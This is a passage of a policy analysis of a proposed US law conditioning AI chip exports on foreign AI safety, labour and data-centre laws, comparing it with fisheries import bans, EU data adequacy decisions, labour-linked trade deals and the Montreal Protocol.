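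Human-rights review is the best existing precedent for considering values other than security in export decisions. BIS has long considered human rights when reviewing exports of crime-control equipment, such as fingerprint readers. In October 2020 it extended this to most other controlled goods, so an official reviewing a chip sale can ask whether a foreign police force would use the chips to track dissidents. BIS has also put companies on the Entity List for human-rights abuses, including several in Xinjiang in June 2021 over forced labour, which is about as close as American export controls come to a labour standard.

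BIS was judging what particular companies had done, unlike the approach in section 4. It can refuse a sale to an abusive police force even if the country has an excellent constitution, and approve a sale to a hospital even if the country has a poor one. This suits the aim of not supplying harmful uses. A reviewer also weighs human rights against other considerations, so a good or bad record doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The review applies only where the exporter needs a licence, and AI chip exports to most of the world don't need one.

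Several bills in the current Congress would have changed what officials must consider. H.R. 5022, in the House, would require them to consider human rights and American jobs when making decisions about advanced chip exports. However, it would protect American jobs, while section 4 would require other countries to protect their own.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December. In January 2026, BIS adopted much of the same idea in a rule that makes exporters to China certify that American customers won't have to wait, although it doesn't give those customers a formal right of first refusal.

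The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat large chip sales to countries of concern somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress notice of a proposed licence and 30 days to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Members could object to a sale for any reason, including the buyer country's treatment of its workers, but the bill wouldn't require foreign governments to pass particular laws.

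The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly let BIS control the rental of chips over a network. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, but according to WilmerHale it had not become law by 18 November 2026. By then, BIS had already issued its remote-access rule without it. Like the Moratorium Act, each of these bills will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

The committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act shows that members of both parties will support tighter chip controls aimed at China. It isn't evidence that they would support refusing chips to Japan over its labour law. A drafter who wanted to use that support could start with a bill about countries of concern and add a human-rights test for particular buyers, since BIS already has staff who do that work. A test of national labour and environmental law would be harder to add because BIS has almost nothing in place for it.

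## Writing the standard and judging foreign laws against it

The Secretary of Commerce, who would have to apply section 4, already runs a comparability test for seafood imports. The department's National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) decides whether other countries protect whales, dolphins and seals from fishing gear about as well as the United States does, and bans seafood from fisheries that don't. The European Commission runs a similar test for countries that want to receive Europeans' personal data. NMFS and the Commission have both had to answer questions that section 4 leaves open.

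### Same text or same effect

One requirement is that data centres must not raise consumers' electricity bills. One country could pass a law that bans such increases. Another could make data centres pay for their own grid connections and power stations, which might keep bills down just as well. The second country would fail a test based on the text of its laws, but would pass one based on their effect if bills stayed flat.

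The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure marine mammals "in excess of United States standards", but doesn't define those standards. Under a 2016 rule from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), a foreign programme has to be "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. According to NMFS's *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025), the programme must achieve comparable results but doesn't need identical rules. Demanding identical rules is harder to defend in trade law, as the United States found in a dispute over shrimp and turtles that a later section covers.

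One part of the fisheries test is stricter. A country must prohibit fishermen from killing marine mammals on purpose, or have a reliable way to certify that its exports don't come from such killing. NMFS refused any fishery that failed this part, whatever its other merits. Low-risk fisheries had to pass only this part, but riskier ones also had to pass the test of results.

A test of effect needs something to measure. American regulators calculate how many animals a population can lose each year to human causes and still recover:

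limit = minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

For the Māui dolphin, an endangered species in New Zealand, NMFS used a growth rate of 0.04 and a recovery factor of 0.1. With a population of 54, the limit is

54 × ½ × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.108 dolphins a year

or about one death every nine years. A conservation group objected that New Zealand's own limit was ten times higher.

Section 4's requirements have no such formula. Officials could count union members on a building site and measure electricity bills, though they would have to estimate what the bills would have been without the data centre. But there is no agreed measure of whether the gains from AI benefit workers, let alone whether a product review protects the future of humanity, so on those points officials would probably end up comparing the wording of the laws.

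### Law on paper or law enforced

Under Section 4, a law only has to be in effect, but NMFS also checks whether it works. NMFS withdrew its approval of several Mexican gillnet fisheries because Mexico hadn't shown that it enforced rules to protect the vaquita, a porpoise close to extinction.

Checking enforcement takes a lot of evidence. Each country had to send NMFS ten kinds of information, including estimates of marine mammal deaths, details of its monitoring and copies of its laws. Many governments had never counted their dolphins, so NMFS gave them a table of published population estimates to choose from. The agency also had to work from translated laws. *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings*, by the agency's international director (Cole 2025), explains that NMFS deferred to each country's reading of its own law where the meaning was unclear.

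Such deference would be risky for chips, because a government that wants 20,000 H100s has an incentive to read its own labour law generously. Under a chip rule, officials could instead ask for records of wages paid at data centres, inspections carried out, and AI products that the regulator refused or sent back. If a regulator had never refused anything, officials would want to know why, though it wouldn't necessarily be lax.

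### All the limbs or a weighted score

Section 4 appears to require a country to pass all three tests, on AI safety, labour and environmental law. The alternative is to score each test and add up the results. For example, officials could score each out of 100, give safety half the weight and labour and environment a quarter each, and set the pass mark at 60.

| | Safety | Workers | Data centres | Weighted score | Result if every limb needs 50 | Result if the weighted score needs 60 |
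|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 60 | Fails | Passes |
| Country B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 57.5 | Passes | Fails |

Country A passes on the weighted score despite doing almost nothing for workers. A drafter worried mainly about dangerous AI might accept that, but a union that supported the bill for its labour provisions would not. The weights also let two points on workers make up for one on safety. If no amount of job protection should compensate for weak safety law, the rule needs a minimum score for safety.

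### How the fisheries test has worked

The fisheries test took more than half a century to reach full operation. Environmental groups petitioned for action in 2008, and NMFS issued its rule in 2016 with what it called a "one-time only" exemption of five years. It then extended the exemption three times, by four years in all. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026), a lawsuit and a settlement spurred the government to carry out the import provisions for the first time since 1972. Countries applied in 2021, and NMFS announced its findings about four years later, in September 2025. The bans began on 1 January 2026.

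| Result in September 2025 | Nations | Share of US edible seafood imports, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed for all their fisheries | 89 | 52% |
| Refused for some fisheries | 34 | 47% |
| Refused for all fisheries | 8 | 0.05% |
| Didn't apply, so refused | 4 | About 0.4%, nearly all from Venezuela |

NMFS refused 240 of roughly 2,500 fisheries, just under 10%. It barred almost no major supplier's entire trade, because it judges fisheries one by one and a country refused for its gillnets can still sell fish from its other boats. Even so, Cole put the trade linked to the fisheries refused in the second group of countries at about $3.6 billion a year. Section 4 would require Commerce to judge each country as a whole, so Commerce couldn't refuse chips for one kind of data centre and allow them for another.

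NMFS has since changed several decisions. NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* records that New Caledonia, Grenada and Ireland received approval for all their fisheries in March 2026, and Suriname did in June. A country refused in September could therefore gain approval within a year.

Courts have faulted the quality of the decisions. In August 2025 the U.S. Court of International Trade held that NMFS had acted arbitrarily when it found New Zealand's dolphin protections comparable. The agency hadn't identified the American monitoring standard that New Zealand supposedly exceeded. It said that New Zealand monitored 90% of fishing in the dolphins' habitat, but charts in its own files suggested figures between 2% and 70%. It also made a typing error, giving the dolphin population as 43 instead of 54.

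The ruling settled little, because new findings soon replaced the old one and the court dismissed the case as moot. The same group then sued over the next finding. In *Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) let that case proceed but declined to ban the fish in the meantime.

Importers also sued, challenging NMFS's refusal of swimming-crab fisheries in Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. The industry's National Fisheries Institute said the refusals would have blocked as much as 89% of American imports of pasteurised blue swimming crab, according to SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports* (2026). The government settled by suspending the ban and agreeing to reconsider the refusals. But it had already promised environmental groups in another settlement that it would ban fish from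 every refused fishery by 1 January, so those groups went back to court. In May 2026 NMFS approved the crab fisheries of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam and refused those of the Philippines, which ended the dispute.

A chip test would invite the same two kinds of lawsuit. Nvidia might challenge a decision to refuse Japan, and an American union might challenge a decision to approve Germany. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies, but section 4 is not part of that statute. A drafter should state whether courts can review the findings, who can sue, and whether sales continue during a lawsuit.

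### How the data test has worked

Under EU law, personal data can go to another country without further safeguards if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's highest court interpreted adequate protection as protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own (CJEU, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision*, 2015). The Commission proposes a decision to make this finding, a board of data-protection regulators gives an opinion on the decision, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it.

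The European Commission found data protection adequate in eleven countries and territories under the EU's 1995 directive, including Switzerland, Argentina and Guernsey, and it kept all eleven decisions after a review in January 2024, according to Reed Smith's *11 retain EU data transfer adequacy*. Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States brought the total to 15. The Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page lists two additions since then, the European Patent Organisation in July 2025 and Brazil in January 2026. The Commission has therefore approved 17 in about 26 years, while the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) judged 135 countries in one round.

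*EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger) reports that Brazil's formal procedure began in September 2025 and took less than five months. Brazil's law was already close to the EU's, so officials had less to argue about. No country has AI, labour and data-centre laws close to those in the Moratorium Act.

The court has twice struck down the Commission's decisions on the United States. The first, from 2000, relied on a scheme that American companies could join voluntarily. The court struck down that decision in 2015 because the Commission had examined the scheme without establishing whether American law itself protected the data. The scheme didn't bind American intelligence agencies, and national security requirements took precedence over it.

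A second decision, made in 2016, lasted four years, until the court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that an ombudsperson didn't give Europeans adequate legal protection (DataGuidance, 2020). The EU's lower court upheld a third decision, from July 2023, in September 2025. It held that safeguards have to be essentially equivalent but institutions don't have to be identical, so it didn't matter that the executive branch rather than Congress had created the American review court (eucrim, *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*). The French politician who brought the case appealed on 31 October (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

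Both decisions failed because of surveillance law, not the commercial privacy rules that companies had signed up to. A chip test could fail in the same way if officials read a country's AI statute but ignored another law that exempted its army or secret police.

When the court struck down the 2016 decision, it left standard contractual clauses valid, so companies could still send data under a contract that contained the necessary safeguards (Wahl 2020, *EU-US Data Transfers*). Similarly, under the fisheries system, an importer can bring in some products from a country with a refused fishery by certifying that they came from somewhere else. Section 4 has no such alternative, but a drafter could add one by allowing chips to go to a data centre in a country that fails the standard if the operator accepted the labour and environmental terms by contract.

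### Who decides, and how often

In both systems, subject specialists do most of the assessment. NMFS employs people who study marine mammals, and the Commission consults Europe's data-protection regulators. The Secretary of Commerce's staff work on export controls, so a better clause would have the Labor Department judge the labour requirements, the Energy Department judge the power requirements, and the Secretary issue the final decision.

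The fisheries findings expire at the end of 2029, though NMFS can revoke one earlier and a refused country can reapply at any time. The EU has been less regular, and some of its older data adequacy decisions had stood for more than 20 years before the Commission published its first review of them under the current law. The decisions on the UK, which do have an end date, were due to lapse in mid-2025, but the Commission extended them for six months and then renewed them until the end of 2031, subject to periodic review, according to CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*.

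An expiry date on a finding makes officials review the country's laws again, but it leaves a data-centre builder unsure of being able to buy replacement chips in five years. A finding could last four years if the Secretary had to reopen it whenever the country repealed or suspended one of those laws.

### Which workers the law should protect

People who call for AI rules that protect workers may have three groups in mind. A translator in Seoul may lose work because a model does it more cheaply. An electrician in Johor may wire a data centre on a site with poor safety and no union. A contractor in Nairobi may label data all day, marking objects in photographs, rating a chatbot's answers or sorting violent text so that a model learns to avoid it.

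The worker provisions cover the translator by requiring policies against job displacement and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public. The data-centre provisions cover the electrician by requiring union jobs and prevailing wages. Neither set mentions people who label data. The list of worker measures in the text published by the U.S. Congress is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that the gains of AI must also benefit the Nairobi contractor. But the list doesn't address piece rates, short contracts or the strain of reading violent material.

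The interests of these groups can conflict. More data centres mean more work for electricians but may reduce the work available to translators. A country could meet the data-centre part of the standard with well-paid union construction jobs while doing nothing for people whose work is replaced by the AI running in those data centres.

Adding data labellers to the standard would be hard, because they often live in a different country from the company that buys the chips. German employment law doesn't protect a contractor in Kenya, so the drafter would have to ask specifically for a law that could, such as one that makes German companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, helps some labellers inside the EU. It presumes that people who work through an online platform are its employees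 if the platform controls how they work.

### China's pre-release review and the EU's AI Act

China comes closer than the EU to the government approval before release that the safety limb requires.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is legally a filing, but in practice officials test a public chatbot before it launches and can hold it back. An exporting country that compared only the texts of laws might therefore mark China down for lacking an approval requirement, even though it would count the review in China's favour if it looked at practice.

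The EU's AI Act has no general approval step. The developer of a very large model has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release. For most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the duties don't apply yet, and companies will check their own compliance when they do. Independent bodies assess some products, such as medical devices, before sale, but these bodies are often private. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model or have the model withdrawn after release.

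The comparison changes when officials judge foreign laws against the safety limb's aims, which include protecting privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity. China's measures protect personal data and forbid discrimination, but they also require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese officials test whether chatbots avoid forbidden political topics. Someone who values free speech would call that a threat to civil rights. The EU's Act deals directly with fundamental rights and the large-scale risks of powerful models.

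China's system also has a large gap, because the measures don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. So although China is nearer to the required procedure and the EU to the required purpose, a strict official would find that neither meets the standard.

None of the other six countries comes as close to prior approval. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but not to get approval. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give advice but not impose fines. Neither the UK nor the UAE has a general AI statute, though the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with companies. Malaysia has relied on voluntary guidelines and was still drafting an AI bill at the start of 2026. India came closer in March 2024, when its technology ministry told platforms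 to get government permission before offering under-tested models, but it dropped the requirement about two weeks later.

### Whether any country meets the worker limb

On a strict reading, none of the eight does. Several have older laws that protect existing jobs, but their parliaments wrote them to address other causes of job loss.

India comes closest on paper. Its Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, makes factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers get government permission before they lay people off. But this requirement doesn't cover the call centres and software offices where AI is more likely to replace people. The code also makes employers pay 15 days' wages into a retraining fund for each worker they retrench.

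Chinese law can protect office workers. In a case Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a map-data worker just because it had switched to AI. Japanese law voids dismissals that lack objectively reasonable grounds. South Korean employers that want to cut staff must show an urgent business need and try to avoid dismissals first. EU law makes employers consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, and many member states add stronger protection. British employers can make people redundant when they need fewer of them, after consultation and with statutory pay.

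These laws slow job losses or make them more expensive. They don't help young people who never get hired because AI does the entry-level work, and much of the displacement may happen this way.

Laws for sharing AI wealth are even harder to find. All eight countries tax companies, but none is known to have a law that directs wealth from AI to the public. The UAE could argue that the state shares the profits because its investment funds own large stakes in AI companies. But most workers in the UAE are foreigners, who have no claim on that money.

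### Strict and lenient results

All eight countries also fail the data-centre part of the standard if it is read strictly. All of them give data centres public support, such as grants, tax breaks, cheap land or state investment. Residents in the democracies can generally object under planning law, but a higher authority can usually overrule them. Project labour agreements are an American arrangement that other countries have little reason to copy. The UAE fails on any reading because it bans unions, and Chinese unions must belong to one official federation.

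Some parts of such a standard already exist. The EU requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, and it restricts subsidies without banning them. South Korea requires a study of the effect on the power grid for sites that draw 10 megawatts or more. Malaysia raised electricity charges for large data centres in 2025, which may help keep the centres' costs off household bills.

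In the table below, a strict reading requires every item in a limb to appear in binding law with roughly the same coverage. A lenient reading accepts binding law that serves the limb's main aims by other means, even if some items are missing. Each cell gives the strict result first. The lenient results are judgements, and another official could reasonably reach different ones.

| | Safety | Workers | Data centres | All three |
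|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (most member states) | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| China | No / Unclear | No / Yes | No / Unclear | No / Unclear |
| South Korea | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Japan | No / No | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |
| UK | No / No | No / Unclear | No / Yes | No / No |
| UAE | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Malaysia | No / Probably no | No / Unclear | No / Unclear | No / Probably no |
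| India | No / No | No / Unclear | No / Unclear | No / No |

Under the strict reading, no country can get chips for large-scale AI, so section 4 is an export ban. Under the lenient reading, South Korea and most of the EU pass, but only because officials overlook the subsidies and accept ordinary employment law as a response to AI. Japan and the UK still fail because they chose to rely on voluntary cooperation with AI companies. China might pass, in which case an H200 could go to Shanghai but not to Tokyo. That would surprise most people who have worked on American chip controls.

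The bill does not specify which reading the Secretary should use, and a new Secretary could switch readings even if no country had changed its laws. A narrower standard would leave less room for that. For example, the safety limb could require a country to have a public authority with the power to block the release of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations until it passes specified tests. None of the eight clearly meets that standard today, but a legislator in Tokyo or Brussels could see which power was missing and draft a law to add it.

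## Estimating whether other countries would change their laws

A Japanese legislator who knows which law to draft also needs a reason to draft it. The strength of that reason depends on what Japan could get in place of American-controlled chips and on whether its government believes the United States would withhold them.

### A decision rule

Let V be the value of US-controlled chips to a country, A the value of the next best supply, and C the cost of passing the law, including the votes and allies that the government expects to lose. If the country legislates, it ends up with V − C. If it refuses, there is a chance p that Washington carries out the threat and leaves it with A. Otherwise it keeps V at no cost. On average, refusing is worth V − p(V − A), so the country does better by legislating if

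p × (V − A) > C

The table applies this to two imaginary countries, with invented figures in billions of dollars a year. Ruritania, from the earlier example, has almost nowhere else to buy chips, while Borduria has a Chinese supplier ready to fill most of its orders.

| | Ruritania | Borduria |
|---|---|---|
| Value of US-controlled chips (V) | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the next best supply (A) | 2 | 7 |
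| Chance that the threat is real (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss from refusing, p × (V − A) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the law (C) | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Legislates | Refuses |

Ruritania will pass the law if it thinks p, the probability of losing the chips otherwise, is above 37.5%. Borduria has no reason to pass it even if it is certain to lose the chips, because switching suppliers costs it no more than the law does.

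The rule assumes that a country gets its chips once it has passed the law. If there is only a chance q that American officials will accept the law, the condition becomes

(p + q − 1) × (V − A) > C

Suppose Ruritania estimates q at 80%. The left side falls from 4 to (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) × 8 = 2.4, which is less than 3, so Ruritania no longer legislates. A ten-point drop in q lowers the left side by as much as a ten-point drop in p. Section 4 of the Moratorium Act makes the ban mandatory, which should raise p, but the meaning of "comparable" is unclear, which lowers q.

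Section 4 also makes refusal less damaging to a country than it might seem. The country keeps the chips it already has and can rent more in American data centres, though the domestic moratorium would limit how many are available. Smuggled chips raise A as well.

Some governments want the required law for their own reasons and would pass it without any threat. This makes earlier cases hard to judge, because the exporting or importing power can easily take credit for a law that would have passed anyway.

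### How much of the supply Washington controls

No official statistic divides the world's AI chips by which government controls their export. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. That figure measures who has the computers, regardless of who made the chips, and China's share includes a lot of American hardware. Leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

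Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data-centre products in its latest quarter. Morgan Stanley, as quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the Chinese market for computing power could reach 646 billion yuan (somewhat over $90 billion) by 2030. Even if Chinese suppliers made every sale in that market, they would earn less from it in a year than Nvidia now earns from data centres in three months. The comparison is crude, because prices differ and the two figures may not count the same products. But the US government also controls exports of chips from AMD, Google and Amazon, so the share of the 2026 supply under its control is almost certainly a large majority.

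It is much harder to work out how many of those chips go to any particular country. Nvidia reports that customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 38% of its revenue in the quarter ending 26 July 2026.

| Headquarters of the direct customer | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
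| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion | 1% |

Germany, Japan, Malaysia and the UAE all fall under "everywhere else", and together they obviously use more than $1.3 billion of Nvidia's products a quarter. The table doesn't show this because Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and it warns that the chips may go to another place and another user. A sale counts as Taiwanese if a Taiwanese manufacturer builds the chips into a server for Frankfurt, but may count as American if Amazon puts the same chips in its own Frankfurt data centre. The figures also include gaming chips.

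The 38% share is also unstable. The share was 30% for the first half of the financial year, so it was only about 22% in the first quarter. Most of the jump came from Taiwan, where sales rose from $12 billion to $27 billion. Foreign use of AI chips probably didn't grow that fast in three months, so the change reflects who placed the orders more than where the chips were used. Figures in the *Segment Information* note of Nvidia's annual report work out at 31% for the whole of the previous financial year.

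To find out what Germany could lose, a drafter would need shipment records or a survey of the chips installed in German data centres.

### What Huawei can offer instead

Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier, and its current chip for running large models is the Ascend 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the chip at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 8,000. That is half the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2023. Tom's Hardware shows a gap twice as large, apparently because it uses the H200's advertised rate for data full of zeros. Nvidia's new R200 is more than 17 times as fast as the 950DT on the same measure.

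The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. Chips running a model spend much of their time reading the model's weights from memory, and the 950DT moves 4.0 terabytes a second against the H200's 4.8. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times. By TPP, they would equal about 81,000 H100s or 9,000 R200s. A country that mainly wants to run chatbots and office software would lose less by switching to Huawei than one that wants to train frontier models.

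Huawei's bigger problem is that it doesn't make enough chips for Chinese customers. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight component supply. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way", though it supplies limited numbers to countries with particularly strong demand. Three months earlier, Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that the company was thinking of taking the chips to Latin America.

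"Limited numbers" may be enough for one small country. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth $494 million. That is less than half a percent of what Nvidia earns from data centres in a quarter. Huawei could plausibly supply Malaysia, or Egypt, where it is also bidding, but not the whole European Union as well. Section 4 would cut off dozens of countries on the same day, so they would compete for the same few chips, and A would be lower for each of them than if Washington had cut off only one.

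Opponents of chip controls think this advantage won't last. In late 2025, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell predicted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that Chinese chipmakers would soon meet demand at home and then compete with American ones worldwide. Xu's statement suggests that Howell was wrong about the timing. Howell also argued that controls push China and other countries to design products without American technology. One year of shortages doesn't refute that argument, because it concerns a longer period.

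Huawei's published plans give some idea of how long that period might be. It expects to sell the 960DT, twice as fast as the 950DT, from early 2027, and the Ascend 980, about seven times as fast, in 2029. The 980 would still do 8-bit arithmetic at less than half the speed of the R200. Tom's Hardware also says that Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting huge numbers of them, which uses a lot of electricity and makes its systems unattractive to anyone who can buy from Nvidia or AMD. But a country cut off under section 4 could no longer buy from either company.

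### How governments have reacted to conditional supply

Foreign governments experienced a loss of access to American AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

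The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Commerce had not published any criteria, so no parliament could have ended the interruption by passing a law. The episode therefore doesn't test whether countries will legislate to get American technology. It does show what governments start to think about when supply stops, which in Macron's case was dependence rather than French AI law.

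Most of Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to smaller countries is about raising A. They suggest negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing capacity with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a reserve. Open-weight models help a country that has lost access to an American model, but not one that has lost access to chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need ten H200s just to hold the model.

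Even allies will spend heavily to avoid depending on a single foreign supplier, as satellite navigation shows. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The possibility of losing GPS was enough to prompt this, though none of them had lost it altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from a single supplier are never fully credible.

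Chips are harder to replace than satellites because a rival needs a whole supply chain as well as money. Europe has one essential part of that chain, the Dutch company ASML, and could refuse to cooperate with the US long before it could replace Nvidia.

The evidence from Malaysia is mixed. It considered using Huawei's chips although American officials had warned other countries in 2025 that using one of them, the 910C, could violate US export rules. Its plan to make data centres disclose their chips and power use would be a substantive change in regulation, and fear of American controls is a plausible reason for it. But disclosure takes little effort, and the government may also want the data for planning its power grid.

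### Labour conditions on trade

Governments have much more experience of attaching labour conditions to trade, nearly always by offering or withholding access to their own markets.

The 1999 textile agreement between the United States and Cambodia is the best-known success. The United States then limited clothing imports by quota. Under the agreement, Cambodia's quota would grow by 6% a year, and by up to 14 percentage points more if its factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core international standards. The United States refused the first bonus in December 1999, but granted part of it the following year, after Cambodia agreed to let the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, inspect the factories. The bonus reached the full 14 percentage points for 2004.

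The Cambodian government required factories to accept inspections in order to export to the United States, and the ILO published the results for each factory by name. The ILO reported that factories paid wages more accurately, although excessive overtime and union disputes continued. Employment in the industry roughly tripled.

The design had several advantages over section 4. The bonus was worth money to factory owners every year, it could go up or down, and an outside body collected the evidence. The agreement also rewarded Cambodia for enforcing a labour law it had passed in 1997, rather than requiring a new one. When the worldwide quota system ended in January 2005, the bonus lost its value. The inspections continued, partly because foreign clothing brands wanted them.

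The European Union also tried to influence Cambodia, by threatening to withdraw trade preferences, and failed. Cambodia could sell almost anything to the EU free of tariffs under a scheme for the poorest countries. After the government arrested the main opposition leader and the courts dissolved his party, the European Commission opened a review in February 2019. In August 2020 it withdrew the preferences for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth €1 billion a year. Cambodia made limited changes to its trade union law but did not restore the party, and in 2023 a court sentenced the party's leader to 27 years for treason.

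The decision rule explains the difference fairly well. In 1999, the government gave up little by accepting better factory inspections. The EU's normal tariff on clothing is 12%, which comes to €120 million a year on €1 billion of clothing. To avoid that tariff, the ruling party would have had to allow the return of a rival that had won about 44% of the vote in the 2017 local elections, and it might have lost power in a fair election.

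Since 1984, the United States' general trade preferences for developing countries have included a worker-rights condition. To stay eligible, a country must be "taking steps" to give workers internationally recognised rights, and unions or campaign groups can petition for a review. Because the test is progress, a poor country can pass without reaching American levels. Kimberly Ann Elliott, in *Preferences for Workers?* (2000), judged that about half of some thirty reviews had contributed to at least some improvement.

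Conditional trade benefits have less influence when they are small. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, the United States suspended the country's tariff preferences. These covered less than 1% of Bangladeshi exports to the United States because they excluded most clothing. Bangladesh amended its labour law within weeks, but it was also facing public anger, demands from foreign brands and the possible loss of European preferences, which did cover clothing.

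The biggest legal changes have come before trade agreements took effect, while the larger country could still walk away. Oman allowed trade unions by royal decree in July 2006, while the US Congress was considering a trade agreement with it. Mexico rewrote its rules on unions and collective bargaining in May 2019. The new North American trade agreement listed what the law had to contain, and Democrats in the US Congress wanted the law in force before they voted. Roughly four-fifths of Mexico's exports go to the United States, so refusing would have been very expensive. Mexico's new president also wanted much of the reform himself.

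Statistical studies find something similar, with reservations. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) found that countries became less repressive under trade agreements whose benefits depended on human rights, while agreements that only mentioned human rights made little difference. It measured torture, killings and political imprisonment rather than labour law. Moonhawk Kim's *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) found that countries improved labour rights before they signed trade agreements with the United States.

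A country that is already improving may be more likely to sign or be offered a strict agreement. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt (2013) took this into account when they re-examined the human-rights result, and found little sign that the binding terms reduced repression. Kim's finding has a similar problem, since a government that plans to reform may also want closer ties with Washington. The cases of Oman and Mexico are strong evidence that the condition had some effect, but they don't show how often it works.

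### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It also threatened to cut off CFC trade with countries that did not join. Members could not import CFCs from those countries from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries too.

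An exemption let members trade normally with an outsider if a meeting of the members found that it was complying fully with the limits and had reported its data. Taiwan could not join because it was not in the United Nations, but it followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports. Section 4's comparability test has a similar purpose, but the treaty's limits were percentages of a country's use in 1986, which officials could check against reported figures.

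Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that its trade bans were essential, because without them CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty (leakage). The bans were credible because the treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. Countries that stayed out therefore faced exclusion from a large market from the start, and that market grew as others joined. South Korea, which had its own CFC industry and exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

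Other factors helped the trade bans work. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and every country had a direct interest in avoiding skin cancer. Developing countries also got ten extra years to switch and, from 1990, a fund to pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after securing a promise of money. The trade bans raised the left side of the rule and the fund lowered C, but nothing in Section 4 would lower C.

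### Conditions on nuclear fuel

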